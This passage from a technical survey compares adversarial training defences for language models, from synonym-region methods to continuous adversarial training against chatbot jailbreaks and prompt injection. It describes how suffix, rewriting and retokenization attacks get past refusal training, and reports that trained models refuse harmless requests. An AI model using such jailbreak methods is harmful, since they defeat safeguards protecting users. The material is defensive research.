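| none | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

A larger radius clearly helped against TextFooler. Against BERT-Attack, it helped PGD but not FreeLB, which did best at the smallest radius. Li, Xu and colleagues treat 0.01 as FreeLB's usual setting, but Zhu and colleagues used it for only one small task and chose 0.15 to 0.6 for the others. The first row therefore understates FreeLB's performance at its original settings.

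The last two rows are identical, so the perturbation presumably never reached a norm of 1. An average AG News item has 44 words, of which the attacker may change 13. A ball of radius 1 contains 13 swaps only if each moves a word's embedding by 0.28 or less. FreeLB++ probably improved robustness to many texts outside the region it trained on, so containment is probably not the whole explanation for its success.

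Accuracy on unaltered text peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a norm limit, then declined. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that after too many steps the perturbed examples no longer resemble the originals.

In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) converted those examples back to text. They ran about 30 large ascent steps on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods and replaced each perturbed embedding with the nearest token, which turned "already lost out on" into "strong lost partners love". They also found that training with so many steps that tokens often changed made the model less robust. The perturbation had moved far enough to reach other words, but the gradient led it to words that raised the loss, regardless of their meaning. This is the real-model equivalent of the opposite word in the two-dimensional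 example. Text attacks make such mistakes too. In the same news item, TextFooler replaced "majors", meaning golf tournaments, with "commandant".

The gains from FreeLB++ also depend on the data. Formento and colleagues tested it on MR, a set of short film reviews. Under the TextFooler attack, BERT classified 13.8% of the reviews correctly after ordinary training and 16.4% after training with FreeLB++. The two were almost equal under BERT-Attack, and FreeLB++ did slightly worse under TextBugger. Results for the original FreeLB conflict more sharply. In *Virtual Data Augmentation*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that FreeLB lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB from 31.0% to 13.7%, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues found that FreeLB nearly tripled BERT's accuracy. The attacks seem to have differed in strength, since plain BERT scored 31.0% in one study and 10.3% in the other, and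 a defence's rank may depend on such details.

### Regions built from synonyms

Another response is to change the region's shape. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) sets out the properties a good region should have. It should contain every allowed substitute (inclusiveness). Subject to that, it should be as small as possible (exclusiveness), because a loose region produces perturbations that teach the model nothing useful. It should also be continuous and convex, so that a gradient search can move through it. The convex hull of a word and its synonyms, which is the triangle in the two-dimensional example, is by definition the smallest convex set that contains them all.

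Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), describes each point in the hull as a weighted average of the word and its synonyms. In the example, weights of 0.2 on the original, 0.5 on the first synonym and 0.3 on the second give the point (0.5, 0.36). The gradient search adjusts unrestricted numbers, which a softmax function converts into positive weights that sum to 1, so the search stays inside the hull without projection.

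Most points in the hull still match no word, so ASCC subtracts the entropy of the weights from the search objective as a penalty. Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when all words have equal weight, so the penalty steers the search towards the corners of the hull, where the real words are. For a convolutional network on IMDB, the penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

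Each word has its own hull, and no shared radius limits the total perturbation, so all the words can move to their synonyms at once. The hulls cover every combination of listed synonyms, and an average IMDB review has $6^{108}$ such combinations.

Dong and colleagues compared regions under the Genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts. An LSTM (a recurrent network) classified 1.0% of attacked IMDB reviews correctly with ordinary training, 20.1% with a separate ball around each word (the best result from several radii), 64.7% with rectangles and 79.0% with ASCC.

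These differences come from the word list as well as the shape. ASCC and the rectangles used the attacker's list of substitutes, while the ball used no list. Training on actual words from that list, chosen with a gradient estimate as in HotFlip, reached 72.5% accuracy under attack. Most of the advantage over the ball therefore came from using the attacker's list, and the hull added 6.5 points. For BERT on IMDB, ASCC raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

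Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, use the same kind of hull but start from random points in it. They draw the word weights for each point from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive weights that sum to 1. Its parameter controls how evenly the weights are spread. When the parameter is near zero, almost all the weight goes to one word, as in a real swap. When it is very large, every sample is close to the plain average of the words, which is (0.33, 0.4) in the example. Small values worked best. After sampling, a gradient search moves the point to a more harmful place in the hull, and the model trains on the points along the way.

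This method also draws random points at test time and averages the model's predictions over them. If an attacker has replaced *good* with *decent*, the points come from the hull around *decent*, which may overlap only slightly with the hull around *good* used in training. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues therefore widen the training hull to include synonyms of synonyms, with less weight on the more distant words.

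In an ablation on IMDB, the full method classified 75.4% of reviews correctly under the Genetic attack. Accuracy fell by 45.0 points without the wider hull and by 34.6 points without the gradient search for adversarial points inside it. Removing the averaging of predictions at test time lowered accuracy by only 9.4 points.

The search matters because harmful substitutions are rare and random sampling mostly misses them. A few well-chosen words nearly always fooled BERT, but Yang, Huang and colleagues estimate that for more than 90% of the texts they examined, at least 90% of random substitutions left the prediction correct. An LSTM whose input words were replaced with random synonyms in training and at test time reached only 8.1% accuracy under the Genetic attack, compared with 77.2% with the Dirichlet method.

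All of these defences fit their perturbation region to a list of synonyms, but a real attacker may use a different one. Li, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this on AG News with TextFooler. When the defences used the attacker's list, the Dirichlet method reached 44.9% and ASCC 39.0%. With a different but overlapping list, they fell to 28.7% and 28.2%, compared with 19.1% for plain BERT. FreeLB++, which used no list, reached 51.5%, higher than either method achieved with the attacker's list.

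Two methods try to avoid this dependence. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues mix the embeddings of the entire vocabulary, with weights from a masked language model and some added noise. The weights depend on how well each word suits the context, so the method needs no synonym list. It raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 32.7% to 45.0% on AG News but made no difference on IMDB.

SemRoDe, the method of Formento and colleagues, returns to using real words. It runs an existing attack on part of the training data and compares the model's internal features for the original and attacked texts. In the original model, these features form two separate distributions with a large Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. During training, SemRoDe penalises a related measure of this gap, which brings the distributions together.

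On MR, BERT trained this way on TextFooler's examples classified 39.0% of reviews correctly under TextFooler's attack. Training on examples from PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a dictionary database, gave 38.2% against the same attack. So resistance carried over between word lists, at least among attacks that swap words. A small embedding ball doesn't cover text attacks, and Formento and colleagues expect that text-based training likewise won't help against perturbed embeddings that match no token, because the model never sees any in training.

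### Edits that change the number of tokens

A perturbation within a ball or hull keeps the number of tokens fixed, because adding $\delta$ to the embedding matrix can't create or remove a column. If an attacker inserts a word into "a good film", the new matrix has four columns and the old one has three, so no perturbation of the old matrix can produce the new one, whatever the radius.

Padding the shorter text with an empty token would make the shapes match without making the texts close. An insertion at the start of a 100-token text moves every later token along by one place. In a column-by-column comparison, this counts as about 100 swaps between unrelated words, which by the square-root rule needs ten times the radius of one such swap. Reordering is a milder case of the same problem, because exchanging two words keeps the length but counts as two swaps between words that may be unrelated.

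Paraphrases also usually change the length of the text, as do the suffixes that attackers append to harmful requests to make a chatbot comply. One remedy, used by the chatbot training method MixAT, is to centre the perturbation ball on a rewritten prompt instead of the original.

Swapping a single word can change the number of tokens in the input. A common word is often one token, while a rarer synonym may be two or three, and a typo can break a familiar word into fragments. Attacks such as TextFooler choose words without regard to how the target model tokenizes them, so some of their successful swaps presumably lie outside every fixed-length ball. If a model resists those swaps after embedding-space training, the reason can't be that the ball contained them.

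Splitting the same text into different tokens is the cleanest test of this limit, because the letters stay the same. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution". A tokeniser might represent it as one token, but the same vocabulary may also allow *re*, *v*, *ol* and *ution*, or ten single letters, so one column of the embedding matrix becomes four or ten. The meaning doesn't change, so the correct label can't be disputed as it can with synonyms. However, an attacker needs direct control of the tokens, because text typed into a chatbot normally gets the standard split.

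Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a roughly one-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles, such as counting the letters in a word. Its accuracy fell by 29.8% when they replaced the standard token splits with random ones. The puzzles probably exaggerate the effect because they depend on the make-up of words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, given ten solved examples in its prompt and no extra training, lost 11.5 points on the puzzles when the question was split differently, and between 1.2 and 5.2 points on six tests of general knowledge and common sense.

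Training on random splits largely fixed the problem for the smaller model. After training with one extra split for every two tokens, its accuracy on the puzzles stayed nearly constant at up to three extra splits per token, and it lost no accuracy on standard text. Robustness still depended on which splits the training covered. The first sampling method that Steger and colleagues tried favoured some splits and could never produce others. Models trained with it handled random splits well, but when an attacker searched for the most harmful split, they did noticeably worse than models trained on evenly sampled splits.

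Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, prove for generative models that splitting the prompt into different tokens during training leaves the best possible model unchanged, while doing the same to the text the model has to predict raises the lowest loss it can reach. If a word has two equally likely splits, the best possible model gives each a probability of 1/2, which adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the loss even when the word itself is certain.

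They also measured distance by counting added tokens, which suits these edits, so a text with one split token is as close to the original as an edited text can be. They tried 526 single splits in 20 sentences on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 and measured how each changed the loss on the correct continuation. The median split raised the loss by 0.11, and 39% of the splits reduced it. The worst split raised it by 4.02, making that continuation about 56 times less likely. Inputs at the same small distance can therefore have very different effects, and an average over random splits is a poor guide to the worst case.

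An attacker can use such splits to get a harmful request past a model's refusal training. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned models to respond to a differently split prompt as they would to the standard one. Training on only harmless prompts moved the model's internal representations of differently split harmful requests most of the way towards the standard ones, but the attack success rate only fell from 40.0% to 31.5%. Bringing the representations closer was not enough to restore the refusals, and the training data had to include harmful prompts.

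Fine-tuning on split prompts also helped against some attacks that it did not include, but this depended on the training objective. Only one of the objectives tested, matching the model's internal representation at the last position of the prompt, improved resistance to adversarial suffixes on all three models.

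## Transfer to unseen text attacks in large generative models

Attacks on classifiers try to flip a label, while attacks on chatbots, called jailbreaks, try to obtain a reply that the chatbot would normally refuse to give. A suffix attack appends a string of tokens, found by automated search, to a harmful request. A rewriting attack replaces the request with a new version, usually written by a second language model. Attackers also reuse jailbreak prompts written by people. For chatbots, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful reply.

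These attacks nearly always change the prompt's length, so they fall outside the perturbation ball. If training on perturbed embeddings protects a chatbot against them, the protection has transferred to inputs the training did not cover.

### How continuous adversarial training works

An earlier method, R2D2, made chatbots more robust by training them on adversarial suffixes, but finding one suffix took more than 2,500 passes through the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which replaces the suffix search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the harmful request. This cut the time for a training update on one GPU from 1,568 seconds to 3.2.

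Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Instead of raising the loss on a correct label, CAT's gradient search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply most likely. Training then holds $\delta$ fixed and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid X_u)\big]$$

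The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful reply. Suppose that under the perturbation the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply a probability of 0.1. The two terms are then 1.61 and −2.30. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.001, the terms become 0.22 and −6.91. The first term can't fall below zero, but the second has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering it long after the probability of the harmful reply had become negligible. CAT puts a cut-off on each term to prevent this.

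A model that refused every request would do well on both these terms. The third term, the utility loss, therefore trains the model to give the usual replies $y_u$ in ordinary conversations $X_u$ from the public UltraChat collection. CAT does not perturb these conversations.

Unlike FreeLB, CAT gives each token its own perturbation radius. The radius is still small, at 5% to 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Two embeddings of equal length separated by 10% of that length have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so even the larger radius probably includes hardly any other tokens.

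Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a variant, CAPO, that does not need ordinary conversations for training. It measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful reply, compared with the original model's log-odds on the unperturbed request. The loss is the squared difference between this increase and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.25$ the target is 2, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of a refusal by about 7.4. Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount, which should make the model less likely to drift towards refusing everything.

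### The first evidence of transfer

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether this kind of training carries over to text attacks in five models: Gemma (2 billion parameters), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2. They attacked each model with 40 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, using one suffix attack and two rewriting attacks. CAT considerably raised the average robustness of every model. Gemma and Zephyr improved against all three attacks, but one of the rewriting attacks still often succeeded against CAT-trained Phi-3-mini and Mistral. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted all three attacks on every request.

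An ablation supports the view that the perturbations caused the improvement. Training Gemma with the CAPO loss on unperturbed requests did not make it more robust, so extra training in refusal was not enough. Perturbations computed with one gradient step worked about as well as those computed with ten, but reduced the model's ordinary ability slightly more.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding perturbations and its loss under suffix attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size produces with only four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma. This is weak evidence that embedding perturbations can stand in for text attacks in general.

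The size of the effect is also uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a rewriting attack on Zephyr succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) ran the same type of attack on the released versions of both models and got the opposite order, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. Both teams used only 40 requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. Differences in attack settings or chat formatting may have contributed. Xhonneux and colleagues had already noticed that R2D2's behaviour depended heavily on whether they used the chat format.

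### Moving the centre of the ball

MixAT keeps CAT's small perturbations but starts some of them from paraphrases of the harmful request. A language model writes each paraphrase using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the gradient search then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. Half of the training batches use paraphrases and the other half use the original requests. MixAT therefore trains on small balls in embedding space around many phrasings of each request, rather than only on the ball around the original, as CAT does.

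Dékány and colleagues tested the models with plain harmful requests and six types of attack. Their main measure is the share of requests for which the plain version or at least one attack drew a harmful reply. This is stricter than an average because different attacks succeed on different requests. The table gives their results for Zephyr, in per cent. The last column shows how often the model answered 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

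| Training | Paraphrase attack | Suffix attack | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 65.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT, released model | 40.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| paraphrases only | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| CAT and paraphrases, separately | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
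| MixAT with some suffixes | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

At least one attack succeeded for 28 of the 40 requests on the CAT model and for six on the MixAT model. CAT transferred well to suffix attacks, which it never trained on, but much less well to paraphrases. This may be because a suffix attack leaves the original request in the prompt word for word. CAT trained the model to refuse that request under many small disturbances, and the suffix may act like another one. A paraphrase removes the wording the model was trained on.

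A model trained only on paraphrases had the opposite weakness. It resisted paraphrases, but more than half of the suffix attacks still succeeded. CAT and paraphrase training therefore protect against different attacks, and neither was enough alone.

The evidence is weaker that the perturbations have to be centred on the paraphrases. Training on perturbed requests and unperturbed paraphrases in separate batches cut the combined rate to 22.5%, only three requests more than MixAT. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rate was 37.5% with separate batches and 25.0% with MixAT, a difference of five requests. Both results favour MixAT, but the samples are too small to be conclusive.

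The test paraphrases came from the same family as those used in training, so MixAT's zero in the paraphrase column isn't evidence of transfer. The suffix column is a better test, and so are two rewriting attacks that MixAT did not train on. Neither rewriting attack succeeded on any request. Adding suffixes to the training mix further lowered the success rate of suffix attacks, but raised the estimated cost of training Zephyr from about $11 to $80. Plain CAT cost $20, more than MixAT without suffixes, mainly because it ran for 760 steps instead of 300.

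The attacks also had to be updated as the model changed during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance, using the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded doubled for both Zephyr and Llama 3, reaching 52.5% for Llama 3. A fixed set of attacks covers the weaknesses the model had before training, but not those that remain or appear as it changes.

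MixAT's advantage held for larger models. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT. The figure was 100% with no defence, and training on paraphrases alone did not lower it.

### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which other researchers developed at about the same time as CAT, perturbs the model's hidden-layer activations instead of its token embeddings. These activations already combine information from several tokens, so a small change to them might correspond to a larger change in the text.

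Dékány and colleagues had trouble tuning LAT. At least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests to one version they trained on Zephyr. Another version reduced this to 52.5%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A Llama 3 model released by LAT's developers did much better. At least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests, compared with 82.5% for CAT and 25.0% for MixAT. The LAT model also answered 63.6% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while MixAT answered only 40.0%. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the published code, so their poor results for LAT may be due as much to tuning as to the method.

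### Widening the set of requests

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of CAT's developers, argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the main problem lies outside the ball around each training prompt. They split the error in adversarial training into two parts. One comes from failing to find the worst point near each training prompt, and the other from training prompts that don't represent the range people might write. CAT reduces the first but leaves the second, which would explain why a chatbot can resist an elaborate suffix and still answer when someone translates the request or changes its tense.

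Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. This lets it write prompts that might have led to a given harmful reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and applied CAT to these 1,600 prompts. The generated prompts were more varied than those from a suffix or random-variation attack, and more of them worked on other models.

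Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on real prompts differs from that on generated prompts by at most $2M\eta$. Here $M$ is the largest absolute value of the worst-case loss, and $\eta$ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for a harmful reply. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. If $M$ is 5 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the average losses differ by at most 1.

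The bound explains why better generated prompts should help, but it guarantees little about the trained model. Nobody can measure $\eta$, because the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. The bound also applies to the generator's unfiltered output, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes that distribution.

Hu and colleagues found DAT substantially more robust than earlier methods. They compared it carefully with CAT, tuning the settings on CAT, reusing them for DAT and giving both the same number of updates. However, one of the test attacks used diffusion-generated prompts, a kind of attack DAT had trained on. The results on the suffix and rewriting attacks in the same test are better evidence of transfer.

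### What the robustness costs

The table of Zephyr results shows that after CAT, the model refused or failed to answer about half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, although its MMLU accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 54.8%. Xhonneux and colleagues pointed out that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this problem because researchers usually run them without the chat format, and a model may refuse far more often with it. They found that the R2D2 model would refuse even "Tell me a story", because the harmful requests in its training data were also phrased as commands.

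*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* reports a larger comparison, which tested six models with 100 harmful requests, four suffix attacks and two rewriting attacks. It also measured each model's ordinary ability by how often a judge model preferred its replies to ordinary instructions over those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

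The same experiments tested a new method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT's loss when the singular values of the embedding matrix are very unequal. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The penalty follows from a theorem about a simplified model. The table shows the average success rate over the six attacks and the win rate, both in per cent.

| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
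|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.86 | 36.66 | 65.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 90.96 | 15.76 | 29.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.70 | 67.51 | 65.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 85.99 | 45.71 | 29.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.14 | 77.07 | 74.06 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 63.96 | 41.75 | 40.37 |

CAT lowered 35 of the 36 attack success rates; the other, for a suffix attack on Llama 2, rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. This is good evidence that robustness from training on perturbed embeddings transfers to text attacks, and it comes from a different team and a larger set of requests than the original study.

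Some models lost much of their ordinary ability. Mistral's win rate against the older model fell from 90.96% to 15.76%, while Qwen2.5's fell only from 91.14% to 77.07%. The experiments used the same radius and loss weights for every model, and Mistral might have kept more of its ability with other settings. But a low attack success rate is not, by itself, good evidence of robustness when a model has become this much worse at replying to any prompt.

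ER-CAT gave Vicuna and Mistral much higher win rates than CAT did, but attacks on them also succeeded slightly more often. On the other four models its win rate was lower than CAT's, by 16 points on Llama 3.1. ER-CAT also differs from CAT in more than its new penalty, because it reduces the weight of harmful requests in the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. A smaller weight on refusals could improve ordinary replies even without the penalty. Varying the strength of the penalty on Vicuna and Qwen2.5 did not change robustness or win rate in a consistent direction. No run used the smaller weight without the penalty, which would have separated the two effects.

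None of these chatbot tests measures OOD accuracy on an ordinary task. The attack success rate measures whether the model refuses harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, while MMLU and the win rate measure how much ordinary ability the model keeps after training. CAT perturbs only harmful requests, so its results can't show what perturbing ordinary text would do.

### Comparisons with training on text

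The main argument for perturbing a large model's embeddings, that searching for harmful text is too slow, is weaker than it was in 2024. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on actual adversarial text to protect it from prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions meant to take control of an AI agent. For each training example, a second language model made 240 attempts at an injection, and training used the most effective one.

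An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, was trained on injections from a fixed template, and attacks adapted to the defended model succeeded more than 95% of the time. When an attacker had 800 attempts at each task in a test of AI agents, the success rate was 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the new model. Part of the improvement came from a new loss that, like CAPO's, compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on a clean input. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable drop in ordinary ability on nine benchmarks. Prompt injection may be easier than jailbreaks to defend against without such a drop, because the model only has to continue the user's task, whereas a jailbreak defence has to teach it to refuse.

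Tamber and colleagues directly compared training on embeddings with training on text. They studied models that score texts: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which rate chatbot replies. Success is easier to define for attacks on these models than for jailbreaks, because an attack works if an edited irrelevant passage comes first or an edited bad reply scores higher than a good one.

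Given enough edits, most attacks succeeded regardless of how the model was trained, so the number of edits needed is more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average number of edits for a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and higher numbers mean the model was harder to attack. Simple edits are changes such as typos and deleted words. Gradient-guided swaps are HotFlip-style token replacements, and fluent swaps take their replacements from a masked language model.

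| Model | Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 |
| Reranker | perturbed embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 |
| Reranker | gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 |
| Reranker | simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 |
| Reward model | ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 |
| Reward model | perturbed embeddings | 148 | 123 | 66 |
| Reward model | gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 |
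| Reward model | simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71 |

Perturbing embeddings made both models more robust to every attack in the table, but training on text helped more. The last column gives the fairest comparison, because none of the methods trained on fluent swaps. In that column, perturbing embeddings raised the number of edits needed to attack the reranker by about 3, while the two text methods raised it by 23 and 27. Increasing the perturbation radius did not close the gap. The exception was a small BERT-based retriever, where perturbing embeddings worked slightly better than training on gradient-guided swaps against two of the three attacks.

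None of these methods gave much protection against inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the reranker's score for it 21.1% of the time after ordinary training and 20.1% after training on perturbed embeddings. Training on inserted sentences cut this to 0.2%, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits and swaps. Tamber and colleagues got the broadest protection by combining embedding perturbations with all three kinds of text change. They then used a reward model trained this way to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. A judge model rated this chatbot's replies better in 46.3% of comparisons with a chatbot trained using an ordinary reward model, and worse in 42.6%. The rest were ties.

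Unlike the chatbot studies, this one also includes a test of OOD accuracy. Tamber and colleagues trained the reranker on four collections of questions and factual claims, and their tests included seven other collections on subjects such as finance, medicine and climate change. They scored each ranking from 0 to 100, with more credit for relevant passages near the top. The average score across the seven collections was 51.1 after ordinary training, 51.7 with perturbed embeddings, 51.2 with gradient-guided swaps and 52.0 with simple edits.

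These differences are small enough to come from chance variation between training runs. About two-thirds of the gain from simple edits came from one collection, Climate-FEVER, in which models must find evidence for claims about the climate. It closely resembles FEVER, one of the training collections. The method that most improved the reranker's resistance to gradient-guided swaps barely changed its OOD score.

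## What is proved about embedding perturbations and input robustness

The chatbot experiments show that training on perturbed embeddings can protect a model against altered text, but not why. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) give the first theoretical analysis of this question, using a model far simpler than a chatbot.

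### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (2, 6) and (−1, −3), followed by the number 4. The second number in each pair is three times the first, so the answer is 12. The next prompt may use a different multiplier, which the model has to work out from the new examples.

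Fu and Wang study the many-dimensional version of this exercise, in-context linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden task weight vector $w$, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution. The prompt contains $N$ example inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with labels $y_i=w^\top x_i$, and a final query input $x_q$, whose label the model must predict. The inputs come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

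The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax. Its embedding matrix $W^E$ turns each input $x$ into $W^Ex$, just as the matrix $V$ turned one-hot vectors into token embeddings. The model multiplies each embedded example by its label, averages the results and compares the average with the embedded query:

$$\hat y_q=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,W^Ex_i\Big)^{\!\top}A\,W^Ex_q$$

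Here $A$ combines the attention layer's learned weights. Fu and Wang start the layer's other weights at zero and prove that they stay there. For the pairs (2, 6) and (−1, −3), the average product is (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5. If $W^E$ is 1 and $A$ is 0.4, the prediction for an input of 4 is 7.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 12.

In training, the adversary adds a vector of length at most $\epsilon$ to each embedded example $W^Ex_i$. In testing, it adds a vector of length at most $\rho$ to each of the last $M$ example inputs, before the model embeds them. These last examples represent a jailbreak suffix. The robust risk $R$ is half the squared prediction error under the worst test attack, averaged over prompts.

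### How the perturbations become a penalty

The exact worst-case training loss is hard to minimise, so Fu and Wang replace it with a surrogate, a simpler quantity that is never smaller than the original. It reduces to

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y_q-y_q)^2\big]+2\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|A\,W^Ex_q\|^2\big]$$

The first term is the error on unaltered prompts. The second penalises large attention weights, and the penalty grows with the radius. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances of the input coordinates. Ridge regression uses the same kind of penalty to make predictions less sensitive to the data.

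The surrogate has an exact solution for any given embedding matrix:

$$A\,W^E=B^{-1}\,W^E\Lambda,\qquad B=\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,I+W^E\,\Gamma_N\Lambda\,(W^E)^\top$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Gamma_N$ is $\frac{N+1}{N}\Lambda+\frac1N\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)I$, which is close to $\Lambda$ when the prompt has many examples. The radius appears only in $B$. A larger radius makes $B$ larger and its inverse smaller, so the prediction depends less on the examples.

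The effect is easiest to see when each input is a single number with variance 1, the prompt has very many examples, and the embedding multiplies every input by $s$. On an unaltered prompt, the trained model's answer is then $g$ times the correct one, where

$$g=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\epsilon^2}$$

With no perturbations, $g$ is 1 and the model answers correctly. If $s$ is 1, a radius of 0.5 gives $g=0.8$, so when the correct answer is 12, the model answers 9.6. At a radius of 1, it answers 6. An attacker who alters the examples has less influence on such a model, but the model's answers are too close to zero even without an attack.

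### The bound

The theorem depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix. A 2×2 matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and its singular values are the distances from the centre of the ellipse to its edge along the long and short axes. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values 2 and 0.5. In a direction with a small singular value, the embedding compresses its inputs, so a given step in embedding space corresponds to a larger change in the input. An embedding perturbation of 0.05 corresponds to an input change of 0.05 if the singular value is 1, and 0.5 if it is 0.1.

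Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ be the singular values of the trained embedding matrix and $\sigma_{\min}$ the smallest. If the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, Fu and Wang's bound is

$$R\le\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\mathcal{O}$ notation omits constant factors that depend on $\Lambda$. The radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so the bound falls as the radius grows if everything else is fixed. Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why continuous adversarial training works against jailbreaks.

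The proof seems to be missing a factor of $M$. If all $M$ perturbations shift the prediction in the same direction, their combined effect grows with $M$ and its square with $M^2$, so the attack term should be $M^2\rho^2/N^2$. The correction doesn't change the role of $\epsilon$.

### A falling bound and a rising risk

An upper bound only limits how large the risk can be, so the bound can fall while the risk rises. This happens in the one-number model. Suppose a weak attacker can move a quarter of the examples by up to 1, and a strong attacker can move all of them by up to 3. The table compares the exact risk with the bound, with the constants restored and the attack term corrected. The embedding multiplier $s$ is 1 throughout.

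| Training radius | $g$ | Weak attack: bound | Weak attack: risk | Strong attack: bound | Strong attack: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.06 | 0.02 | 11.00 | 2.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.68 | 0.06 | 7.40 | 2.24 |
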